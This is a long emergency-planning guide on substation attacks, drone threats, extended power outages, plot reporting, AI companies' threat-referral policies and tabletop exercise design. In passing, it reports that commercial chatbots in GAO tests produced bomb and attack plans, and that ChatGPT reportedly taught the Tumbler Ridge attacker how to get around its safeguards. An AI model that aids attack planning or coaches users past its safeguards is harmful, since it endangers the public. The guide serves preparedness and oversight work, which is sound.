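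Crews should treat all equipment as energized, including broken equipment and the fence. The lines bringing power into a substation may still be live even when the neighborhood is dark. Automatic systems can restore power to a line after a fault, and some equipment holds a charge after disconnection. The ground can also be dangerous. Current from a damaged line spreads through the soil, and the ground's voltage falls with distance from the line, so a person's feet may be at different voltages, which drives current up one leg and down the other. Anyone caught near a fallen line should keep both feet together and shuffle away.

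The utility has to disconnect the equipment, make sure nobody can switch it back on, test it and ground it. If someone at the utility says "We've shut it off" over the phone, they may mean only that the equipment is disconnected. The incident commander should ask which equipment the utility has made safe, who tested it and where the safe area ends, then repeat the answers back.

The police and the utility can end up waiting for each other, because the utility won't send a worker into a place where there may be a gunman and the police shouldn't search among live equipment. The control room can remotely disconnect as much equipment as possible while officers search outside the fence. A small team of officers can then enter with a utility worker, who decides where they may walk. The police and the utility need to agree on this in advance, because the worker will need body armor and the officers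 will need a briefing on electrical hazards.

Waiting for the operator to disconnect the power is hardest when someone inside is injured, but a rescuer who touches a person in contact with live equipment is likely to be injured too. While they wait, medics should prepare to treat burns, an irregular heartbeat and injuries from a fall. The commander should tell the control room that a life depends on disconnecting the power, which may persuade the operator to cut off more customers than the utility would otherwise accept.

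A large transformer can hold thousands of gallons of oil that insulates and cools it. Water, which firefighters would normally apply quickly, conducts electricity and can turn to steam beneath the surface of hot oil, throwing burning oil outward. Until the utility confirms that the equipment is safe, the usual approach is to let the transformer burn, keep people out of the smoke, and protect nearby buildings from a safe distance. After that, foam may work better than water, but only if the department has enough to cover the whole fire, because covering part of it does little good. The commander should also keep oil and runoff out of drains and streams, and ask whether the oil contains PCBs, toxic compounds found in some older equipment.

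Crews should treat a damaged drone on the ground as cautiously as a suspicious package. They should leave it where it is, move people away, keep radios and phones away from it, and call a bomb squad to decide on the safe distance. A drone that appears to be carrying nothing may still be dangerous, since Philippi's explosive was lying next to his drone. An ordinary drone can also catch fire if its battery is damaged.

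Most drones near a substation will not be part of an attack. The drone may belong to the utility, and one call to the utility can confirm this. *The Risk of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (“Drones”)*, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reproduces the E-ISAC's warning signs, which include several drones together, no lights at night, a hidden operator and loose wires. The E-ISAC recommends judging the signs together because any one of them may have an innocent explanation. Utility Dive quotes a specialist who says that most drone incidents near infrastructure seem to involve surveillance, though that surveillance could help someone plan an attack later. A dispatcher should therefore log a sighting even if the drone has left.

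After the fire is out, investigators will want to keep everyone away, while the utility will want to begin repairs. In an outage on the scale of Moore County's, each hour of delay leaves 45,000 customers without electricity for another hour, but careless repairs might destroy the only evidence of who attacked the substation. The investigators could photograph and search one part of the site at a time, beginning with the equipment the utility needs first, and release each part as they finish.

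### Who may stop a drone

Until late 2025, only a few federal agencies could legally bring down a drone. President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense law. State, local, tribal and territorial police and correctional agencies can now gain the power to detect, track, seize, disable or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat to people, critical infrastructure or certain other protected places and events, according to *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*, a summary by the law firm Woods Rogers. The law also extended the federal agencies' authority through 2028, according to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026).

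Autonomy Global's *Breaking the Law Within the Law* reports that officers need training and certification before they get these powers, and that the FBI has opened a national training center. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) points out that the law then exempts them from statutes that would otherwise make their work a crime, including the Wiretap Act and the ban on destroying aircraft. The exemption does not cover firefighters, medics or a utility's guards. A firefighter who knocks down a drone with a hose could be breaking federal law, and if the drone is carrying a bomb, it might fall on the crew.

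The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security issued a detailed interim rule on July 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio signals, has also acted to help put counter-drone equipment "in the hands of trained local law enforcement officials", according to an FCC statement. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that FCC staff departed from the commission's interpretation of jamming. The dispute matters to responders because a device that blocks a drone's radio link may interfere with other signals nearby. The police should warn the incident commander before using one.

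Few counties are likely to have a certified officer near a substation during the minutes a drone attack lasts. Most would do better to focus on reporting drones quickly and finding the person flying them, which any patrol officer can do.

### The days without power

A dispatch center needs electricity for phones, computers, radios and cooling. Batteries keep the equipment running until a generator starts. But a generator at the center does not power the radio towers, which may be miles away and need their own generators. Managers should test all the generators under the load they would carry in an outage, and ask the utility whether the center and its backup site depend on the same substation. If they do, both sites may fail together.

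Hospitals commonly plan for 96 hours without outside help, five hours less than the Moore County outage lasted. Some do not store 96 hours of fuel and rely on deliveries, but their supplier may have promised the same truck to the county. Emergency power may not supply air conditioning, some imaging machines or much of the kitchen. An emergency manager should ask each hospital how many hours it can run on the fuel it has, what will stop working, and at what point it would begin moving patients.

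People with no electricity at home will go to the hospital because it has power. Many will need only an outlet for a medical device. A supervised charging room, preferably in another building, would keep them from filling the emergency department. Dialysis patients need more help, since many are treated three times a week and could miss two sessions in a four-day outage. Dialysis centers should arrange in advance for treatment elsewhere and tell the county which patients lack transport.

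Water may keep flowing from elevated tanks for some hours, then stop when the tanks run dry. Homes with private wells lose water at once. Low pressure can let contaminated water into the pipes, so the utility may have to tell people to boil it, which is difficult on an electric stove. Fire departments need to know when the hydrants will fail and should arrange for water tankers before then. Sewage pumps also need power, and an overflow can become a health problem.

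Drivers are supposed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but not all of them do. Assigning officers to every intersection would leave none for other work within hours, so it would make more sense to put them on the routes to hospitals and use temporary stop signs elsewhere. Gas pumps also need electricity, so the county should have its own fuel supply for ambulances and police cars, or a contract with a gas station that has a generator.

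The outage will also bring calls about fires started by candles, people stuck in elevators, and potentially fatal carbon monoxide poisoning from generators and grills used indoors. An ambulance crew that finds several members of a family with headaches should suspect carbon monoxide before flu. Calls may also decrease as phones run out of battery, so few calls don't prove that everyone is safe. Sending fire engines to known gathering places at fixed hours gives people without a working phone another way to ask for help.

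The most urgent problem is finding people who depend on electrical equipment at home. Ventilators usually have batteries that last for hours, not days. Oxygen suppliers know many of their customers, and a utility may keep a list of customers with medical needs, but both sources have gaps. Voluntary county registers miss people who don't sign up, and they become outdated as people move or die. The federal emPOWER program is a better starting point for estimating how many of these people there are.

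### A worked example

The Department of Health and Human Services' emPOWER program uses claims to Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and some disabled people, to count beneficiaries who live at home and have certain electrical equipment, such as ventilators, oxygen concentrators, feeding pumps and powered wheelchairs. A public map gives totals by state, county and ZIP code. To protect privacy, it shows any total from 1 to 10 as 11, so adding up the totals for many thinly populated areas will give too high a figure.

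In the invented Alder County, an attack cuts power to about three-quarters of the 80,000 residents for 100 hours. The planner multiplies the emPOWER count in each area by the share of homes there without electricity.

| Area | emPOWER count | Homes without power | Estimated people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main town | 420 | 100% | 420 |
| Second town | 210 | 100% | 210 |
| Western countryside | 100 | 50% | 50 |
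| Eastern countryside | 70 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 800 | | 680 |

This count leaves out people without Medicare, including most children and many working-age adults. If local clinics think these people would add another 25%, the county should plan for 850 people, of whom 30 use ventilators, 400 use oxygen concentrators and 420 use other equipment. The 25% is a guess, and if the true figure were 50%, the total would be 1,020.

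Ten teams that each visit four homes an hour would need about 21 hours to reach all 850 people, which is too long for some of them. The teams could visit the 30 ventilator users in 45 minutes if they had the addresses, but the public map doesn't include them. A public health authority can ask the federal government for names and addresses in an emergency, so Alder County's health department should prepare the request beforehand and use local lists until the reply arrives.

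If half of the 400 oxygen users can stay with relatives or have a generator, 200 will need help. A person using two liters a minute needs 12,000 liters over 100 hours. A common portable cylinder holds about 680 liters, so each person would need 18 cylinders, and the county would need 3,600. If those people instead brought their concentrators to a shelter, the machines would use about 350 watts each, or 70 kilowatts in total, which one medium-sized generator could supply. The county would still need cylinders for the journey and for anyone who can't travel, but it would do far better to bring most patients to a shelter with a generator.

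The shelter then becomes one more building that needs fuel. The time a generator can run is

usable fuel ÷ fuel used per hour

and the table compares it with the 100-hour outage.

| Site | Usable fuel (gallons) | Gallons per hour | Running time | Extra fuel for 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch center | 360 | 5 | 72 hours | 140 gallons |
| Hospital | 4,800 | 60 | 80 hours | 1,200 gallons |
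| Water plant | 1,200 | 25 | 48 hours | 1,300 gallons |
| Radio tower | 120 | 1.5 | 80 hours | 30 gallons |
| Shelter | 200 | 8 | 25 hours | 600 gallons |

The county needs 3,270 more gallons, plus about 2,400 for each extra day of outage, and the first delivery has to reach the shelter within 25 hours. The hospital can wait more than three days, although a supplier might go there first because it uses the most fuel. Keeping tanks full is much easier than finding a delivery truck at night. If all the tanks were only half full when the power failed, the shelter would run out after 12.5 hours and the water plant after 24.

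### The physical security standard and its cost

A standard called CIP-014 legally requires utilities to protect some substations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the grid's reliability regulator, wrote and enforces it under federal oversight. The attack on the Metcalf substation prompted the standard. In a statement quoted in T&D World's *Security in the Sights*, NERC said the aim is to prevent "cascading or uncontrolled outages", in which one failure causes others across a wide area.

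The standard works in steps:

1. The owner of high-voltage transmission equipment studies which of its substations could, if lost, make the wider grid unstable or cause a cascading outage.
2. An independent organization checks the study.
3. The owner tells the operator of any control center that directly controls an identified substation.
4. For each identified site, the responsible company assesses the threats and weaknesses.
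5. It writes and carries out a security plan, which must include how it will contact and coordinate with law enforcement.
6. Another independent review checks the assessment and the plan.

An owner that has identified such sites repeats the study at least every 30 months, and other owners repeat it at least every 60 months. The standard does not require a particular wall, camera or guard, so a utility can fit the protection to the site, but outsiders have a harder time telling whether it is enough.

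CIP-014 does not cover most substations. A substation could serve every home in a county and still fall outside the standard because its failure would not destabilize the wider grid. A four-day blackout like Moore County's is therefore mostly a matter for the utility, state regulators and local planners. The list of covered sites is confidential, but a chief can ask the utility whether its security plans list the right local contacts and whether the phone numbers still work.

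Supporters of a broader standard point out that a local outage can kill people, as the one in Moore County did. NERC considered broadening the standard after that attack and told federal regulators in 2023 that it saw no need to cover more categories of substation, though it wanted better studies of those already covered. Utilities usually recover the cost of protection from customers, so extending the rules to thousands more sites would raise bills, and an attacker might still choose a site without a wall.

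The main alternative to protecting substations is spending on faster recovery. Suppose a hypothetical utility with 100 substations expects two successful attacks in 20 years, each cutting off 30,000 customers for four days, for a total of 240,000 customer-days. Protecting every substation at $2 million each would cost $200 million, or about $833 per customer-day avoided, even if the protection stopped both attacks. Spending $40 million on spare equipment and extra connections that shortened each outage to one day would avoid 180,000 customer-days, at about $222 each. The equipment and connections would also help after ordinary equipment failures.

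The second option looks better with these numbers, but one hospital or a few large substations could change that. If five sites accounted for most of the danger, protecting those five would cost only $10 million. A utility can also do some of each. According to Transformers Magazine, Duke Energy improved both security and resilience after the Moore County attack so that a single failure would not leave thousands without power.

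### Federal assessments of AI risk

Local planners may not have a sound federal estimate of how much AI adds to this danger. In December 2024, GAO reported that the government had not properly made one for any part of the country's critical infrastructure. An October 2023 executive order had given nine lead agencies 90 days to assess the risks, and they produced 17 assessments. All 17 identified uses of AI, and 16 fully identified ways to reduce risk. None measured the level of risk, which requires both the likelihood of an event and the harm it would do, and only one gave the likelihood.

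This omission made it hard for agencies to decide which remedies to fund first, because they didn't know which risks were large. None of the 17 assessments fully matched its remedies to its risks. GAO did not name the sectors behind particular findings, so readers can't tell how the energy assessment did on each point. The agencies blamed the gaps on the short deadline, the speed of change in AI and a lack of data. GAO also blamed the guidance from the Department of Homeland Security, which had not asked for the likelihood or level of risk.

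By December 2023, the department had listed the use of AI to plan physical attacks on infrastructure as a risk, more than two years before GAO's investigators tried it. The department issued a better template in August 2024, and a further framework that November covered the possible harm but still not its likelihood. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to close this gap but does not expect to finish until 2027. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had originally required yearly assessments.

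The Department of Energy's office for energy security and emergency response, CESER, includes technology to protect energy infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks in its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030. Most of the work in the plan concerns computer systems and would do little against a rifle or a drone. A county can work out the local harm from an attack using its own emPOWER counts, fuel tanks and hospital plans, even though it can't estimate the national likelihood of one any better than the agencies did. The same figures apply equally to an outage caused by ice.

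## Noticing and reporting a plot before the attack

One of the two bomb plans GAO obtained included a timeline with advice to create a shell company and buy supplies in several states, ABC News reported. The aim was to avoid police attention, but anyone following the advice would have to register a business, travel and deal with staff in several shops. Other people may see most of these later steps even if the planning was hidden in a private chat.

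### Signs that remain visible

| Sign | Who may notice | Common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an unusual quantity and being unable to explain its use | Shop and warehouse staff | Farming, cleaning or a hobby |
| Repeated visits that focus on guards, gates or cameras | Venue staff, neighbors, guards | Photography, or waiting for someone |
| Repeated drone flights over one site | Utility staff, residents | An inspection or a hobby |
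| A threat against a place or group | Coworkers, dispatchers, people online | Anger, a joke or fiction |
| Telling a friend or relative about a plan | Family, classmates, teachers | Distress or dark humor |

The last sign is probably the most useful, because friends and relatives know what is normal for the person. In 2021, the US Secret Service studied 67 averted school plots and found that they most often came to light because someone noticed what the plotters were saying and reported it. People who confide in a chatbot may tell their friends less, which would weaken this sign, although some will talk to both.

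Firefighters and medics also see inside homes. A crew at a kitchen fire may notice chemicals and wiring that make no sense together. It should leave them alone, move everyone out and ask for a bomb squad. The crew can report what it saw while doing its job but shouldn't search cupboards for the police. HIPAA, the federal medical privacy rule, lets an ambulance service warn the police if it believes in good faith that a warning is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat.

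CISA and the FBI run the Bomb-Making Materials Awareness Program for shops. Its trainers explain to staff which everyday products bomb makers misuse, which behavior should prompt a question and whom to call. An uneasy clerk can decline a sale and note the customer's description and vehicle, but should not try to detain anyone. CISA has estimated that about 250,000 American businesses sell, use or distribute these products. Visiting each for one hour a year would take about 125 full-time staff, not counting travel. Fire inspectors already visit many of these shops, so a department could have them hand out the program's information during routine inspections.

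### From a guard's report to the FBI

Suppose a guard at a substation in Alder County, the invented county with the 100-hour outage, sees the same car beside the fence on three evenings. On the third evening, the driver flies a drone over the equipment. If the drone is carrying something or the driver is cutting the fence, the guard should call 911. Otherwise, the guard should write down the times, the license plate and what the driver did, then call the police and the utility's security desk.

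A police officer first looks for an ordinary explanation, such as an inspection ordered by the utility. If nobody can explain the flights, the police send a suspicious activity report to the fusion center, a state or local office that collects and analyses threat information and shares it with other agencies.

An analyst there compares the report with a national standard, which covers observed behavior "reasonably indicative of pre-operational planning associated with terrorism or other criminal activity". The standard lists 16 kinds of behavior, some of which are crimes in themselves, such as sabotage and theft. The analyst needs further facts before treating the usually lawful kinds, such as photography and asking about security, as signs of a plot.

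The analyst also searches for related reports. A shop two counties away may have reported a customer with the same license plate who bought an odd combination of goods. Neither report would justify much on its own, but together they warrant a prompt investigation. Connecting such reports is the main reason to have a fusion center, and the best way to detect a plotter who spreads purchases across several places.

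If the report meets the standard, the analyst enters it in eGuardian, the FBI's system for sharing such reports. A Joint Terrorism Task Force, in which FBI agents work with local police, then decides whether to look into the driver. It can open an assessment, a preliminary inquiry that does not require evidence of a crime. It can then close the assessment or begin a full investigation.

In an urgent case, the police should phone the task force first and complete the form later. If AI lets some plotters act within days, a report left unread over a weekend may be useless by the time someone opens it. The guard will probably never learn the outcome, since the inquiry may be confidential, but the fusion center can at least confirm that someone read the report, which makes the guard more likely to send another. Many centers also train liaison officers from fire departments, so firefighters know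 whom to call.

### What the police may record

The national standard requires less than "reasonable suspicion", the threshold a federal regulation sets for holding information about a named person in a federally funded criminal intelligence system. Supporters of the lower threshold argue that a report is only a lead, and that waiting for reasonable suspicion would prevent analysts from connecting weak signs. Opponents reply that the police end up holding records on people who did nothing wrong.

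The plaintiffs in *Gill v. Department of Justice* made the second argument. Guards had stopped one of them, a photographer, from taking pictures of a well-known painted gas tank in Boston, and investigators later tried to question him at home. A federal appeals court upheld the government's standard in 2019, but pursuing the photographer was still a poor use of time.

In any report, race, religion and national origin cannot be the reason for suspicion, although they may appear in a description of a particular suspect. Lawful protest, worship and political opinion cannot be the reason either. A guard should write that a man photographed the gate on three evenings and drove off when approached, because an analyst can compare those details with other reports. Writing that a foreign-looking man seemed suspicious is useless and unfair, and may make that man's neighbors less willing to call when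 they notice something real.

### Fusion centers after the changes of 2025

States and cities run about 80 fusion centers. The federal government supports them with grants, access to its networks, and intelligence officers from the Department of Homeland Security. In July 2025, the department planned to cut its intelligence office from about 1,000 staff to about 275, then paused the plan when police organizations objected. Several states also sued that year over cuts to homeland security grants, which pay for some of the centers' analysts.

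A center that lost its federal officers would stay open, because most of its staff work for the state or city, but it would have fewer people who can obtain classified information or find out why a federal agency is interested in someone. But more staff do not guarantee better work. In 2012, Senate investigators complained that the centers' reporting to the department was often poor and late, and they could not find a case in which it had helped disrupt an active plot. The centers' defenders objected that the investigators had ignored much of the centers' work for state and local police.

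It is also uncertain how well federal agencies work with AI companies. In a March 2026 letter, Representative August Pfluger of Texas asked GAO to examine this. Pfluger (2026) was concerned about generative AI and "agentic" AI, which can plan and act with less human direction. According to MeriTalk, the request covered how AI had changed extremists' abilities and federal efforts against them, and how agencies and technology companies cooperate to disrupt misuse. GAO's November report answered Senator Hassan's narrower request about how people could misuse commercial AI.

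Local capacity varies, so a chief should ask the nearest center who answers its phone at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. That is the most important question, but it also helps to know whether the center still has a federal intelligence officer and which fire and EMS officials receive its warnings.

### When an AI company sees the warning first

An AI company can notice a plot before anyone else does because it can examine chats on its own service. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its software flags conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, and that a small, trained team reviews them and can ban the account. OpenAI said it might tell the police if the reviewers judged that there was an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

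Each step can fail. The software may miss a plan disguised as fiction, or flag a real novelist. A reviewer can see what the user typed but not whether there is a rifle in the house. A ban ends the company's help but doesn't change the person's intentions, and the company may no longer be able to see what the person is planning.

The other three companies' published terms permit them to disclose information but don't set out a comparable procedure. Anthropic's 2025 privacy policy allowed disclosure the company considered necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. Google's policy on government requests lets it provide information if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and gives bomb threats and school shootings as examples. The privacy policy of xAI, now SpaceXAI, also allowed disclosure to protect people's safety. Companies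 revise these terms often, so police should keep an up-to-date emergency contact for each company.

US law mostly lets AI companies decide whether to report a plot. The Stored Communications Act allows a communications provider to disclose the contents of messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. The Act does not require disclosure, and courts have not settled how far it applies to conversations with a chatbot. A company that wants to report less urgent cases therefore has to consider whether its users' agreement to its terms is enough to permit disclosure.

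GAO's tests could have shown whether these procedures worked, since the companies did not know that the users were federal investigators. In its summary of results, GAO lists only refusals, removal of information and account suspensions among the platforms' responses. Neither that summary nor the accounts by ABC News and FedScoop mention a company alerting the authorities, though a company could have contacted the police without telling its user.

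The warning could also have come from GAO. In its November 2007 testimony on covert testing, *Investigative Operations*, GAO explained that its investigators stop a test and alert law enforcement if they find a significant and immediate threat to public safety. Future tests would be more useful to the police if GAO reported whether each company flagged the account, whether a person reviewed it, and how long that took.

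### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and then herself. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relies on Guardian reporting, says that OpenAI had first flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

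OpenAI said after the attack that it had considered a referral but had not found the credible and imminent threat its rules required. British Columbia sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on September 21. The province alleges, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, that safety staff had recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders had overruled them. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

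Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, points out that every claim in the suit is untested and that no court has applied a duty to warn to an AI company. The usual comparison is to therapists, who in some states must act when a patient threatens an identifiable person. A therapist knows the patient and can ask follow-up questions, while OpenAI's reviewers had a record of what a stranger typed. However, therapists don't have software that searches every session for violence.

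Outsiders can't easily judge the decision because they haven't seen all the conversations. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI would not give the province the chats. OpenAI is also contesting in court the provincial privacy commissioner's demand for documents, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

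*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist has revealed some of the chats and found that ChatGPT taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. If so, OpenAI missed more than one chance to intervene. The full record would show how specific the warning signs were by June 2025, which matters more to the dispute than how alarming they look now.

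The requirement of an imminent threat was badly suited to this case, because a person eight months from an attack may not have chosen a date for a reviewer to find. A tip in June could still have been useful because the police already knew the household. They had visited over mental health concerns and had once seized firearms, which they later returned. Neither OpenAI nor the police had both these records and the chats.

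OpenAI changed its rules within weeks. It told the Canadian government that it no longer required a user to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack before making a referral, and that it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police.

On October 30, OpenAI announced further changes. ChatGPT would give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks, and would be more cautious after warning signs in recent chats (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). Rijo (*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026) reports that teenagers will also lose access to practical details about weapons, even if they show no violent intent, and that ChatGPT will be able to end chats fixated on violence.

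### How low to set the threshold

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July through September 2026, or just over two a day. It gave no breakdown, and Rijo notes there is no baseline for comparison. The figure could reflect a lower threshold for referral, more violent conversations or better detection. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. It would help if that report gave the numbers of flagged accounts, referrals, and referrals the police found useful.

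The case for reporting more is easy to see after Tumbler Ridge. The case against comes mainly from the rarity of attackers. Suppose that a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its software flags 90 of them, along with one in every 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 people. Under a strict threshold, reviewers refer 80% of the flagged plotters and 2% of the others. Under a lower one, they refer 90% and 20%. (All these numbers are invented.)

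| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters referred | 72 | 81 |
| Other people referred | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share of referrals that concern a plotter | 26% | 4% |

With the lower threshold, police receive referrals for nine more plotters and 1,800 more people who are not planning anything. At ten hours of police work per referral, checking those 1,800 people would take 18,000 hours, or 2,000 for each additional plotter. That might still be worthwhile if several of the nine would otherwise have killed people. But police could instead spend those hours on tips from relatives, which may be more reliable.

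False alarms also do harm beyond taking up police time. Officers who arrive expecting a would-be killer may frighten or injure someone who was writing a story, and a person with unwanted violent thoughts may stop looking for help. Other users will switch to a model on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation. Still, some referrals that uncover no plot are useful because the person is in a crisis and needs help.

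A moderately lower threshold for reporting seems justified when several warning signs appear together, such as repeated talk of killing people and access to a gun, even without a date or target. Fascination with past attacks should not be enough by itself. The company could send such cases to a specialist police unit, which would check existing records before officers visited anyone. That would have brought the two halves of the Tumbler Ridge record together with little effort. The police would also see more people's private conversations, so the unit should delete a report once it has ruled out a threat.

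### What agencies publish themselves

According to GAO, the information in the attack plans was not new. Some of what a chatbot combines comes from local governments, which publish event schedules, building drawings and maps for good reasons. GAO's *Information Environment* (2025) raised a similar concern about the military, describing how devices, online communications and defense platforms leave large volumes of traceable data. A county has far less to hide than the Defense Department, but it too usually approves each document separately, and nobody checks what the documents reveal together.

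A useful review starts with one venue or service and gathers everything the county has published about it, including old meeting minutes and attachments. Staff from emergency management, the police, the utility or venue, and the public records office should then go through the collection together, asking of each item who uses it, what it adds to the rest, and whether a less detailed version would serve the same users.

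| Material | Who needs it | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|
| Event times, exits and accessible routes | Everyone attending | Keep public |
| Staging areas, command posts and radio channels | Responders and the venue | Share only with them |
| Detailed building drawings | Owners, contractors, fire crews | Provide on request and keep a record |
| Maps of flood zones, shelters and outages | Residents | Keep public |
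| Technical details of how utility sites depend on one another | Utilities and emergency planners | Share under an agreement |

Withholding information can be dangerous too. In 2013, a fire and explosion at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. Federal investigators found that the firefighters knew too little about the danger of the ammonium nitrate stored there. The following year, the Texas attorney general allowed state agencies to withhold chemical inventories from the public because terrorists might use them. This made it harder for residents to find out whether they lived near a similar danger. Fire crews can be given full access to a list withheld from the public, but volunteers, schools and journalists often notice problems that officials miss.

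Removing a public document also offers less protection than it seems to. The Department of Homeland Security closed HIFLD Open, its public portal of national infrastructure maps, in August 2025, after volunteers had copied much of the data. Local planners lost a convenient official source, but anyone determined to find the older maps could still look for a copy. Web archives keep deleted pages, and an AI model may have been trained on them before they were deleted. Hiding a substation's address would also achieve almost nothing, because the substation is visible from the road.

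Reviewers will therefore usually achieve more with documents that the county has not yet published. They can leave staging areas out of next year's public event plan and send the locations only to the people who will use them. State public records laws limit what an agency may refuse to release, so the county's lawyer should confirm which exemption applies before the county withholds anything. Each restriction should have an end date, because information such as last year's temporary road closures rarely needs protecting, and residents may want it to understand why ambulances were late.

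## Running an exercise and paying for the work

An exercise is the usual way for a department to find out whether its new evacuation cards, tested generators and fusion center contacts work together in an emergency. The standard American method comes from a Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) manual, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It covers everything from a two-hour discussion to a regional rehearsal, and FEMA encourages planners to adapt it, so a small department can skip most of the paperwork.

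### From objectives to an improvement plan

An HSEEP exercise starts with the priorities of senior leaders, who draw on risk assessments and reports on earlier incidents. A planning team turns those priorities into objectives, and only then writes a scenario to test them. FEMA wants senior leaders involved early and often. One practical reason is that they control the money for fixing the problems the exercise uncovers.

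An objective should be specific enough for two observers to agree on whether the players met it. "The fire, police and EMS commanders agree on one command post and one radio channel within 20 minutes" is a better objective than "Improve communication." Three or four objectives are plenty for an afternoon.

FEMA describes up to five planning meetings but lets organizations with limited resources combine the first two. A simple discussion rarely needs more than that combined meeting. Before the exercise, the team should fix the problems it already knows about, such as a missing phone number for the hospital, so that 16 people don't spend an afternoon on them.

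During the exercise, the organizers release new information in stages, and the players say or do what they would in a real incident. Evaluators compare their responses with the plan and the objectives. FEMA advises telling players in a discussion that they are in a "no-fault environment". A dispatcher who fears blame may not admit that nobody has turned on the backup radio in a year.

The players discuss what went well and badly right after the exercise, in a session emergency managers call a hotwash. The organizers then write an after-action report, and the agencies agree on an improvement plan that gives each correction an owner and a deadline.

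### Choosing the kind of exercise

A tabletop exercise is only a discussion. In a functional exercise, command staff and dispatchers work in real time, but the organizers usually simulate the movement of crews and vehicles. In a full-scale exercise, real crews go to a real site. FEMA uses the word "drill" for a test of one task in one agency, such as starting a generator, though people often use it for a full-scale exercise.

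The staffing figures below are invented, for a medium-sized county that values an hour of staff time at $50.

| | Tabletop | Functional | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People taking part | 16 | 40 | 150 |
| Length | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| Staff hours on the day | 64 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Staff hours of planning | 60 | 250 | 800 |
| Cost of staff time | $6,200 | $24,500 | $100,000 |
| What it can best reveal | Contradictory plans and unclear authority | Command staff or dispatchers who fall behind | Radios, vehicles and equipment that fail in use |

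The full-scale exercise would also need props, fuel and people to play the injured. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a page from an online course, adds that the site is usually large and that someone has to monitor safety, especially around special effects.

For the price of one full-scale exercise, this county could hold 16 tabletops. But it would not learn from them that its radios fail in a hotel basement, because participants talk face to face instead of by radio. A sensible sequence is a tabletop, then a few cheap drills on the weak points it exposes, then a full-scale exercise only when the agencies have a plan they believe in. A department with no plan should first hold a workshop to write one.

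### Ready-made packages and what to change in them

CISA offers a free library of tabletop exercise packages, so nobody has to write a scenario from scratch. According to CISA (2021), the library holds more than 100 sample situation manuals, which give players the scenario, background and discussion questions. CISA also lists the packages that feature a homemade bomb, some of which are for particular industries.

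The closest fit for a fire department is CISA's *Emergency Services Sector Tabletop Exercise Situation Manual* (2020). It combines a computer attack with a vehicle bomb and has three modules: threat buildup, response and continuity of operations. The manual leaves blanks for local objectives. A county more worried about losing electricity than about its computers could keep the response module and replace the computer attack with a power failure.

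GAO's findings justify changing the first module. Threat buildup gives the players hints of an attack, but the faster planning that worries GAO may leave no time for hints. At least one exercise should therefore begin with the explosion, with no earlier warning from the police or a fusion center. It should also take place somewhere the agencies have never planned for, at an hour when the place is full, because the platforms in the bomb tests named specific buildings and times.

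The scenario doesn't need to mention a chatbot, because nobody at the scene would know that an attacker had used one. The county's all-hazards plan may already cover the rest of the response, since it deals with the tasks common to most emergencies, such as command, evacuation, public warnings and care of the injured. If that plan works for a gas explosion and an ice storm, it needs only a few additions for a bombing, mainly on further devices, police protection and evidence.

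The attackers' method should stay out of the scenario too. Players need to know how many people are hurt and which streets are blocked, not how anyone made a bomb. Leaving out the cause is also more realistic, because the first crew may not be able to tell a bomb from a gas leak. A situation manual goes to a dozen organizations and may become a public record, so it shouldn't contain anything that would help an attacker.

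### A worked tabletop exercise

Alder County, the invented county from the outage example, wants to test four things: setting up unified command, dividing patients among hospitals, reaching people who depend on electrical equipment, and keeping the dispatch center running. The scenario begins at a craft fair in a former warehouse, with 900 people inside, no ambulance on standby and no event plan.

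The exercise has twelve players: the fire, police and EMS supervisors, the dispatch supervisor, the emergency manager, the county spokesperson, the warehouse manager, and one person each from the hospital, the health department, the water plant, the electric utility and public works. A facilitator, two evaluators and a note-taker bring the total to 16. The supervisors should be the ones who would be on duty on a Saturday evening, not the chiefs, who would probably be at home.

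The session takes four hours: 15 minutes of introduction, five stages of 35 minutes, a 20-minute break and a 30-minute hotwash.

| Scenario time | New information | Decisions required |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 6:40 p.m. | Thirty callers report an explosion and give two different addresses. Nobody had warned of an attack. | Which crews go, where do they wait, and who takes command? |
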